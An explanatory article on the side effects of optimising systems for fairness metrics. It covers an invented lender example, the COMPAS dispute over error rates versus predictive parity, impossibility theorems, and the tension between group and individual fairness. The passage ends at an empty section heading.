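# Side effects of optimising a learned system for a fairness metric

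## How fairness is measured and how a system is made to meet the measure

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a medical scan or bail treat different groups of people equally, and what to do when they don't. Research grew fast after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk score used in American courts wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Much of this research uses fairness metrics, which are numbers computed from a system's outputs to measure how equally it treats groups or individuals. One example is the difference between the share of men and the share of women the system selects.

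A fairness metric can be used to flag possible unfairness or as a target. When it is a target, the optimiser, the program that adjusts the system, will reach it through whichever change least worsens the system's other objectives. Something the metric does not measure may get worse as a result. The mechanism is mostly arithmetic, as a small lending example shows.

### Scores, thresholds and one lender

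A classifier is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns a label, such as "will repay" or "will default". A program derives a learned classifier from training examples, which are past cases with known outcomes, by searching for a rule that makes few or only minor mistakes on them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the usual method in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. The program learns a score, which estimates how likely the outcome is given the facts. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, so that only applicants who score above it get the loan.

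The right threshold depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a lender earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default. Lending to an applicant with a chance p of repaying earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the lender gains from anyone whose chance is above 1/2. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the general rule. The threshold is the benefit of a correct refusal plus the cost of a wrong acceptance, divided by the sum of the benefits and costs of all four possible results. For this lender, that is also 1/2.

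The lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the score sorts them into three bands.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Average earnings per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 200 | +0.6 |
| 60% | 300 | 300 | +0.2 |
| 20% | 300 | 500 | −0.6 |

The lender accepts the top two bands in both groups, refuses the bottom one, and earns 300 on A and 180 on B.

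### What the metrics count

A confusion matrix compares decisions with outcomes. The matrix below is for this lender. A real lender would have to estimate the "refused" rows, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| A, refused | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| B, accepted | 340 | 160 | 500 |
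| B, refused | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Accepting someone who repays is a true positive, accepting someone who defaults is a false positive, and refusing someone who would have repaid is a false negative. "Positive" only means that the system predicts the outcome in question, which is good for the applicant in lending but can mean jail when a court uses the system to predict crime. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome, here 56% in A and 44% in B.

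Each of the usual group fairness metrics requires some statistic from such a table, or from the underlying scores, to be equal across groups. Here D = 1 means a loan is granted, Y = 1 means repayment, R is the score and G is the group.

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity: the lender selects each group at the same rate, P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).
- Equal opportunity: people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). This chance is the true positive rate.
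- Equalised odds: equal opportunity holds, and so does the same equation with Y = 0. People who would default then also have the same chance of a loan in each group, which is the false positive rate.
- Predictive parity: among those who get a loan, the same share repays in each group, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).
- Calibration: a score means what it says in each group, P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B) = r for every score r.

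| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 70% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 500/560 = 89.3% | 340/440 = 77.3% |
| False positive rate | 200/440 = 45.5% | 160/560 = 28.6% |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 500/700 = 71.4% | 340/500 = 68% |

A lender with accurate scores who holds everyone to one threshold satisfies calibration but fails every other measure on the list. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that accurate scores produce such gaps when risk is distributed differently in two groups, and that closing them often means misclassifying people on purpose. Hardt, Price and Srebro, who proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), focus instead on the applicant. When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, that person bears the burden of the lender's poor information. Equal opportunity is meant to shift this burden to the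 lender, who can reduce it by collecting better data.

None of these metrics guarantees fairness on its own. Hardt and colleagues point out that demographic parity allows a lender to pick qualified people in one group and random people in the other, so long as the percentages match. Even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when base rates differ; a lender with perfect foresight would accept 56% of A and 44% of B. Calibration can also hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. If the two groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy people from minorities in poorer areas. When base rates differ, a lender cannot satisfy both calibration and equal error rates except in special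 cases.

Individual fairness, by contrast, requires a system to treat alike any people who are alike in the respects that matter for the task.

A fairness metric is also an estimate, and sometimes an inaccurate one. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that comparing a single number with a fixed cut-off gives false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. In a group of five people, one changed decision moves the selection rate by 20 percentage points.

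### From metric to constraint

To make a system meet a metric, an engineer usually states an optimisation problem with a limit on the gap. In the form that Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, use, it reads:

minimise (1 − c) · P(D = 0, Y = 1) + c · P(D = 1, Y = 0)

subject to |rate in A − rate in B| ≤ δ

The top line combines two kinds of mistake, refusing people who would repay and accepting people who would default, and c sets their relative weight. The invented lender weights them equally, so c is 1/2. The "rate" is the one the chosen metric equalises, such as the selection rate for demographic parity or the true positive rate for equal opportunity. δ (delta) is the largest gap between groups that the engineer will tolerate. At δ = 0 the groups must match exactly, which can make predictions much worse and is rarely feasible with limited data, so people tend to allow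 a small gap.

Software can let the user set how large a gap between groups to allow. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes one tool in which the gap between two groups can reach twice the "difference bound" the user sets. A user who enters 0.05 may therefore end up with a gap of 10 percentage points.

An engineer can impose the fairness constraint on the training data (pre-processing), on the training objective (in-processing) or on the decision threshold (post-processing). *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the field, uses these standard names.

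Correcting the training data goes back to researchers such as Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. In their toy table of ten job applicants, four of five men were successful and two of five women. One remedy is to change some of the labels. A gentler one is reweighting, which gives some examples more influence than others. According to the documentation of the Holistic AI software library, an example's weight is the expected share of such cases if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by their actual share in the data. In the toy table, half the applicants are women and six in ten applicants succeed, so successful women would be expected to make up 30% of the table. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Successful men get 0.75, unsuccessful women 0.67 and unsuccessful men 2. With those weights, both sexes succeed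 60% of the time, and the system is then trained as usual. However, the correction applies to the data and not to the trained system's decisions. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found that classifiers trained on data corrected in advance still showed substantial gaps.

Their own method changes the training objective. It replaces the plain error with

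error + λ · (gap − δ)

where λ (lambda) is a penalty for breaking the limit. Two procedures then take turns. One finds the classifier with the lowest total, and the other adjusts the penalty according to how far that classifier overshoots. The penalties work like different prices for mistakes on different people, so any learning program that accepts such prices can do the inner step. The result is a mixture of several classifiers, from which the system draws one at random for each decision. Not every metric fits. Calibration and predictive parity concern only the people who received a certain score or decision, and that set of people changes every time the classifier does, which takes both metrics outside the kind of constraint that Agarwal and colleagues can handle.

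Post-processing changes the decision thresholds but not the trained score. For equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues choose one threshold per group so that the true positive rates agree. Equalised odds is harder because the false positive rates must agree too, which generally requires some random decisions. In lending, people above an upper threshold always get the loan, people below a lower one never do, and people in between get it by chance. Hardt and colleagues tested these criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a hypothetical lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. One threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

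### Attribute-aware and attribute-blind systems

A system can apply separate thresholds only if it has each applicant's group as an input when it makes a decision. An attribute-aware system may use a protected attribute such as race or sex at that point. An attribute-blind system may not, so two people with the same other features get the same decision, or the same odds if the decision is randomised. The law often determines which kind a company can use. Yang and colleagues cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars American lenders from making decisions that explicitly depend on race or gender, while in medicine using sex in a prediction may be acceptable.

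Withholding a sensitive attribute such as sex or race from a program does not ensure equal outcomes. Many ordinary features correlate slightly with the attribute, and a program that combines enough of them can reconstruct it. Kamiran and Calders found that deleting the attribute from the data did not always remove the gap. Deleting it can also make the score less accurate for the people the deletion was supposed to protect. Using data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel show that women who scored seven on a gender-neutral risk scale reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time.

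An attribute-blind system can still be trained to meet a group metric. The engineer uses the attribute during training to measure the gap between groups and withholds it afterwards, as in the method of Agarwal and colleagues. But the system can then only favour or penalise features that are more common in one group, which also affects members of the other group who share those features.

### The cheapest way to comply

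Suppose a regulator requires the invented lender to meet demographic parity exactly, and the lender may use group membership. The gap is 20 points, or 200 people. The lender can close it by refusing 200 people in A's middle band, who were worth 0.2 each on average, at a cost of 40. It can also accept 200 people from B's lowest band, losing 0.6 on each, at a cost of 120. Any mixture of the two costs between 40 and 120. An optimiser that minimises cost will therefore refuse the 200 people in A, and no additional people in B will get loans.

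Looser targets reduce the number of people refused, but those people are still in A. With δ at 5 points, the lender refuses 150 people in A, at a cost of 30. American employment guidelines contain a "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, and a lender applying it would refuse 75 people in A. Equal opportunity also leads the lender to refuse people in A, because turning away about 112 people in A's middle band costs 22, while raising B's true positive rate to A's level would take about 264 loans to the bottom band and cost 159. Hardt and colleagues hoped to shift the burden of uncertainty onto the lender, but here part of it also falls on about 67 people in A who are refused loans they would have repaid.

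Levelling down means closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other, or by making every group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) traces it to the outcomes that parity leaves unspecified. Demographic parity holds whether the lender accepts everyone, no one, or any share in between, so long as the share is the same for each group. The cost term determines that share, and the decisions that add least to it when reversed are those made with the least confidence. In the example, these are the decisions about the 60% applicants, who are close to the 50% threshold.

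The three bands make the example harsher than most real data. Yang and colleagues prove that in an attribute-aware system, the best way to meet the constraint is to raise the threshold for the better-off group and lower it for the other. Here, A's threshold rises from 50% to 60%, with a lottery among the people exactly on it, and B's falls from 50% to 40%. Nobody in B gains, because none of them has a score between 40% and 50%, though some would if scores were spread smoothly. Because gaps in the scores are possible, the theorem guarantees only that the worse-off group's rate will not fall.

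An attribute-blind lender has no such guarantee. Suppose the lender sees only each applicant's band. The middle band holds 300 people from each group, so refusing it does not change the gap in selection rates. The top band holds 200 more people from A than from B, and the bottom band 200 more from B than from A, so the selection rates match only if the lender treats the top and bottom bands the same. Accepting both loses money, so the most profitable compliant policy is to refuse the 600 best applicants and the 800 worst, and lend to the middle. A real lender would have more features and would not adopt such an extreme policy, but both groups can lose in realistic cases too, and Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which they do.

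| Policy | Selected, A / B | True positive rate, A / B | Borrowers who repay, A / B | Lender earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70% / 50% | 89.3% / 77.3% | 71.4% / 68% | 480 |
| Parity, refusing people in A | 50% / 50% | 67.9% / 77.3% | 76% / 68% | 440 |
| Parity, accepting people in B | 70% / 70% | 89.3% / 86.4% | 71.4% / 54.3% | 360 |
| Parity, attribute-blind | 30% / 30% | 32.1% / 40.9% | 60% / 60% | 120 |

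An audit that reported only the gap in selection rates would give the last three policies the same perfect score. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise researchers for this practice because reducing two group rates to one difference hides who was made worse off.

A side effect of enforcing a fairness metric is a worsening in something the metric does not measure. When the lender complies by refusing the 200 people in A, 120 of whom would have repaid, those 120 lost loans are a side effect, because demographic parity measures the gap in approval rates and not their level. Another is the gap in true positive rates, which went from 12 points in A's favour to 9.4 points in B's, so the lender now meets demographic parity but still fails equal opportunity, in the opposite direction. The lender's own loss of 40 also fits the definition, but the objective already included that loss and the optimiser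 kept it as low as it could, whereas no term in the objective counted the 120 people.

A side effect must also be caused by the fairness constraint. Applicants in B who would have repaid were less likely to get a loan than those in A before anyone imposed parity, so that disadvantage is not a side effect. To identify a side effect, an auditor has to compare the constrained system with the system the lender would otherwise have run.

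## Pretrial risk scores: equal error rates against equal meaning of the score

The best-known conflict between fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe, now called equivant, sells to courts. In Broward County, Florida, defendants answer a questionnaire soon after arrest. The software uses their answers and criminal records, but not their race, to score the risk that they will offend again from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

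The dispute over COMPAS led researchers to prove that some fairness metrics cannot all hold at once when base rates differ. An engineer who enforces one of them may therefore have to give up another, however good the data or software. Nobody had adjusted COMPAS to meet a fairness metric, so its own errors were not side effects of doing so.

### What each side measured

According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They checked which defendants were arrested again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in these than in low scores. The table gives the results for the 6,150 black and white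 defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
| Flagged as higher risk | 2,174 of 3,696 = 58.8% | 854 of 2,454 = 34.8% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
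| New arrest, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have been labelled low risk.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias and defended the score on the ground of predictive parity. About six in ten flagged defendants were arrested again, whether they were black or white, so a flag meant roughly the same thing for both races. Northpointe regarded the gap in error rates as the natural result of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of risk. It also said that ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner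 in a criminal justice agency". These rates are calculated separately for defendants who were and were not arrested again, and a judge looking at a score does not yet know which group the defendant will belong to.

ProPublica accepted that differing arrest rates would put more black defendants in the higher-risk group, but said this was only part of the explanation. The score overestimated risk for black defendants, flagging 59% when 51% had a new arrest, and underestimated it for white defendants, flagging 35% when 39% did. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. The two viewpoints use different denominators, which are easy to confuse. ProPublica confused them when it wrote that 45% of higher-risk black defendants were misclassified. That figure is the share of black defendants without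 a new arrest who were flagged as higher risk. Of the black defendants who were flagged, 37% had no new arrest.

The two sides also disagreed about whether ProPublica had chosen the wrong cut-off. Counting only high scores as a flag made the disparity larger, with false positive rates of 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also compared likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate), which do not depend on base rates. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, so a flag was weaker evidence that a black defendant would reoffend. ProPublica inferred that flagged white defendants were more likely to reoffend than flagged black defendants, but its own table contradicts this. Multiplying each likelihood ratio by the group's odds of reoffending before the score was known,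 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, gives odds of 1.70 and 1.45, or chances of 63% and 59%.

ProPublica's data also contained an error that went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters could not follow people scored after 1 April 2014 for two years, but dropped only those with no new arrest and kept the rest. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the full file of 7,214. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% for black and 30% for white defendants, and the shares of flagged people with a new arrest fall to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates do not change, because they are computed only from people without a new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. The racial gap in error rates therefore remains after the correction, as does the gap in base rates that helps produce it.

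### Deriving the conflict

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017) reports that groups at several universities and Google then independently asked whether a score could be equally predictive for both races without its mistakes harming one race more than the other. They all concluded that it could not if the two races had different arrest rates.

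*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the shortest derivation. In a group of N people, p is the base rate, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

1. The group contains pN people with the outcome, and the rule flags a share TPR of them. The number of true positives is TPR × pN.
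2. Among flagged people, a share PPV are true positives and the rest are false positives. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive.
3. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives: TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome, so N cancels:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This holds for any rule that flags people, because it only rearranges the counts. Now suppose that two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates. The last two factors are equal and the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. (The exception is a rule with no false positives, for which PPV is 1 and both sides are zero, or one that catches nobody with the outcome.)

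With ProPublica's original counts, the formula gives false positive rates of 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 44.8% for black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 23.5% for white defendants. The first factor, which reflects the base rate, is 1.63 times as large for black defendants. The third, the share of reoffenders who were flagged, is 1.38 times as large, though a different cut-off would have changed that share. The second factor is smaller for black defendants because their flags were slightly more often correct, and this partly offsets the other two. Different base rates account for much of the gap, but not all of it.

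Chouldechova lists the ways to trade one gap for another. The next table shows each one, calculated from the original counts by changing only the results for black defendants.

| Black / white defendants | False positive rate | True positive rate | Flagged people with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 44.8% / 23.5% | 72.0% / 52.3% | 63.0% / 59.1% |
| Equal false positive rate and PPV | 23.5% / 23.5% | 32.0% / 52.3% | 59.1% / 59.1% |
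| Equal true positive rate and PPV | 38.3% / 23.5% | 52.3% / 52.3% | 59.1% / 59.1% |
| Equal true and false positive rates | 23.5% / 23.5% | 52.3% / 52.3% | 70.2% / 59.1% |

The second row removes ProPublica's main complaint and keeps Northpointe's defence, but the rule would then miss 68% of black defendants who go on to have a new arrest, up from 28%. The last row satisfies equalised odds but not predictive parity. A flag would indicate a 70% chance of a new arrest for a black defendant and a 59% chance for a white one, so a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same label differently by race. Chouldechova thinks that giving up equal PPV may be the best choice in some cases, and suggests different cut-offs for the two groups as one way to do it. The rates in the table are arithmetically possible, but whether a real score can reach them depends on how well it separates people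 who will reoffend from those who will not.

Chouldechova cares about error rates because of what happens to people after they are labelled. Suppose a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence. Defendants who would not have reoffended then serve extra time averaging 12 months multiplied by their group's false positive rate. On ProPublica's figures, that is about 2.6 months more for black defendants than for white ones, even though predictive parity roughly holds. Serious criminal records do not explain the whole difference. Among defendants without a new arrest, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones before any adjustment, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

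### The theorem about calibrated scores

Predictive parity concerns a yes-or-no flag and calibration the score itself, and the invented lender met only the second. A separate theorem covers scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three requirements:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
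- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues studied three fairness conditions for risk scores. The first is that a score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in every group, and the third is the same requirement for people who do not. The last two extend equal error rates to scores that have no threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

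The proof needs only a little algebra. In a calibrated system, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome, because every 100 people with a score of 30% include 30 who do. The average score in the group is therefore its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x that of people without it. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

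If x and y are the same in both groups while p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when 1 − y is zero. Everyone with the outcome then scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise, at least one of the averages must differ between the groups. For example, with Broward's original base rates, if calibrated scores averaged 60% among both black and white defendants who had a new arrest, they would average 42% among black defendants without one and 26% among white defendants without one.

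Equal base rates make the three requirements compatible but don't ensure that a useful score will meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns everyone the average score, which doesn't help a judge distinguish one defendant from another. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimated risks without a computer would face the same limit. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three requirements only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They do not recommend which requirement to drop.

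### Estimates of the cost in 2017

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) used the Broward records to produce early estimates of what else would change if a court equalised detention or error rates. The paper values each detention rule at the number of violent crimes it prevents minus c times the number of people it detains, where c is the harm of one detention measured in violent crimes. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c. The paper proves that equalising detention rates or false positive rates generally requires a separate threshold for each race, as in the lending example.

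They then tried this on 3,377 black and white defendants. Because COMPAS scores are coarse and Northpointe had not fitted them to Broward, they trained a new model to predict an arrest for violent crime within two years, using every available feature except race. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. Every rule they compared had to detain 30% of defendants, about the share with a medium or high COMPAS score for violence. They searched for the thresholds that prevented as much violent crime as possible under each of three constraints. These were demographic parity in detention, equal false positive rates, and conditional parity, which required equal detention rates for black and white defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions (none, one or two, three or four, and five or more).

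They repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data, setting the thresholds on 70% of the records and measuring the results on the rest.

| Constraint | Detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional parity | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person. Both columns compare each rule with the single-threshold rule, so the 9% is a relative increase, not nine percentage points. The single threshold detained 40% of black and 18% of white defendants, and 32% and 14% of those who did not go on to commit violent crime. Demographic parity would bring both detention rates to 30%. In a group of this size, that constraint would cause about 175 more white defendants with lower risks to be detained and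 a similar number of black defendants with higher risks to be released.

The estimates depend on choices that another analyst could make differently. They treat all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, although detaining a child's only carer does more harm than detaining someone without children. Because they fix detention at 30%, the court must detain another person for each one it releases, so it cannot meet the constraint by detaining fewer people. The model also leaves out the long-term effects of jailing so many members of one group. The sample came from ProPublica's file on violent reoffending, which, according to Barenstein, has the same error as the general file. The 2017 figures are best read as evidence that the harm could be substantial in one county, not as a forecast for courts elsewhere.

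Using arrests in place of crimes is a deeper problem. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. If the police catch offenders of one race more often, the base rates, the error rates and the calibration check will all be wrong. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing in minority neighbourhoods could lead a model to underestimate the risk that white defendants pose. They think this is less of a problem for violent crime than for minor offences, because the racial mix of people arrested for violent crime is close to the mix found in victims' reports and in people's accounts of their own offending. That supports their choice of violent crime as the outcome, but it is less reassuring about ProPublica's figures, which include non-violent offences.

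Corbett-Davies and colleagues also note that American courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to thresholds that differ by race. They suggest that a court using a single threshold could collect better data, detain fewer people of every race, or replace jail with community supervision so that a mistaken flag does less damage. None of these changes would make the metrics compatible, but each could reduce the number of people harmed or the size of the harm.

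### Meeting several measures approximately

The proofs leave room for compromise, since few regulators need two rates to match exactly. Chouldechova found that letting PPV differ slightly between the races allows a wide range of error rates. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, built a method that uses this flexibility. It starts from an already trained score. For each group, it finds every combination of true and false positive rates that thresholds on the score can produce, including random mixtures of thresholds. It then looks for one combination per group that keeps the chosen gaps between groups within set tolerances and reduces accuracy as little as possible.

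Predictive parity complicates the search because PPV is a ratio. Jiang and Dobriban therefore try many target values for PPV. Fixing a target turns the limit on PPV into a linear constraint on the true and false positive rates, so standard software can solve the problem quickly. The method then randomises some decisions to reach the chosen rates, changing as few of the original predictions as possible. On the COMPAS data and on ACSIncome, a census-based dataset for predicting income, it met approximate versions of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at the same time. It changed few predictions, and the loss of accuracy was close to the smallest possible.

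An example using ProPublica's counts shows how this can happen without contradicting the theorems. Suppose the county cancelled 35% of black defendants' higher-risk labels at random. For black and white defendants respectively, the false positive rates would be 29.2% and 23.5%, the true positive rates 46.8% and 52.3%, and the selection rates 38.2% and 34.8%. PPV would stay at 63.0% and 59.1%, because random cancellation removes correct and incorrect flags in proportion. Every gap would be below six percentage points, but the county would have cancelled about 760 labels, some 480 of them for people who were later arrested again. A careful optimiser can do much better than random cancellation, but it has to work with the same base rates, and tighter tolerances leave it fewer options.

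The two criteria can't both be met exactly, but they can be met approximately, so someone has to decide how large a gap in each is acceptable. A gap of 5.7 points in false positive rates still means about 100 more black defendants are wrongly flagged than if the rates were equal. The method also requires each defendant's race as an input to the decision, which raises the legal difficulty again.

### Whether the conflict is a dilemma at all

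Some philosophers deny that a fair system has to satisfy most of these measures. If they are right, the proofs show only that several statistics cannot all match across groups, and nobody has to sacrifice one kind of fairness for another. Brian Hedden makes the best-known version of this argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). In his example, everyone holds a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and people are divided between two rooms. A program reads each label and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. Hedden considers the program plainly fair because it uses all the relevant information, ignores the rooms and applies the same rule to every coin.

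The program's error rates can still differ between the rooms. If one room holds ten people with 90% coins and ten with 10% coins, and the other holds ten with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins, each room should produce ten heads, so the base rates are equal. The program predicts heads for ten people in each room. It will typically be wrong about one of them in the first room and about four in the second, which gives false positive rates of 10% and 40% and PPVs of 90% and 60%. The program is calibrated in both rooms. Hedden concludes from examples like this that, of the usual statistical measures, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already shown the same effect with two simulated groups of equal average risk.

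Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that people differ from coins in a way that matters morally. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from the records of other people who resemble the defendant in some respects, and the defendant may end up in jail because of what those people did. They argue that a measure that fairness does not require for coins may therefore still be required when a system judges people by group data. The reply shows that a conclusion about coins does not automatically apply to courts, but it does not establish that equal false positive rates are the right requirement for courts.

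In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns what a decision-maker should believe about a person, while the balance of errors bears on how the person should be treated, and that fairness is mainly about treatment. This is close to ProPublica's appeal to the defendant's point of view. A defender of Hedden can answer that if every defendant faces the same threshold and the risks are accurate, the system has treated each of them fairly, whatever the group averages are. Baumann (2025) argues in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that no single measure fits every use. The appropriate measure depends on the setting and on the harms that different people may suffer, so choosing one is partly a moral decision.

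Even if fairness does not require equal error rates, comparing them can help uncover unfairness that calibration misses. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In each group, 20% of defendants reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The official uses black defendants' records to give them scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the official detains only black defendants. Comparing false positive rates would expose the scheme, because the rate for white defendants would be zero.

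The coin example also assumes that the labels are correct. Nobody can check a defendant's true chance of committing a crime, and the evidence that COMPAS is calibrated comes from arrests. If police are more likely to arrest black offenders than white offenders who commit the same crimes, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the risk of crime for black defendants relative to white ones. In that case COMPAS would fail even the one measure that Hedden's argument does not reject, and nobody could detect the failure from arrest records alone.

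## Two applicants with the same score: group fairness against individual fairness

All the measures in the COMPAS dispute compare groups. A system can meet such a measure and still treat two people with the same score differently. The invented lender, for example, meets demographic parity by refusing 200 of the 300 people in A's middle band. Everyone in that band has a 60% chance of repaying, and every applicant in B with the same chance gets a loan.

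A refused applicant in A could make two complaints. The first is that everyone in B with the same chance of repaying got a loan, so the two groups were treated unequally. The second is that 100 people in A with the same score also got loans, and the lender's choice among the 300 was arbitrary because parity gives no reason to prefer those 100. Both harms are side effects of the constraint, since the lender would otherwise have accepted the whole band in both groups, and the gap in selection rates doesn't measure either of them.

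### A definition based on distance

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its standard mathematical form. They start with a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, which is small when the two are alike in the respects that matter for the task. The system M assigns each person a probability of each outcome, such as a 70% chance of a loan. Individual fairness then requires, for every pair of people,

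D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the difference in treatment. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It means that two people's chances may differ by no more than the people themselves do.

Suppose the distance between applicants with the same score is 0. Applicants in the middle band are certain to get a loan in B but have only a 1/3 chance in A, a difference of 2/3, so the lender violates the condition. The complaint within A is harder to capture. If the lender draws lots, all 300 people have the same chance and the condition holds, even though 200 of them get no loan. The condition fails if the lender instead refuses the first 200 in alphabetical order. The lender would profit on average from all 300, so loans are not scarce here, unlike the things people usually share out by lottery.

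Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker keep its own objective and choose the probabilities that minimise its expected loss while satisfying the inequality for every pair. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently, although 2,000 applicants already make almost two million pairs. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same chance satisfies every inequality.

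Enforcing individual fairness can also have side effects. Suppose the distance between two of the lender's applicants is the difference between their chances of repaying. The lender's original policy is then unfair, because it accepts everyone in the middle band and nobody in the bottom one, a difference of 1 between people who are only 0.4 apart. Under an individually fair policy, the lender can earn at most 264, down from 480. It can earn that by giving the three bands loan chances of 60%, 40% and 0%, but half of the 1,200 previously successful applicants then lose their loans. Chances of 100%, 80% and 40% earn the same amount, but 320 of those loans go to people who will probably default.

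### When the two requirements agree

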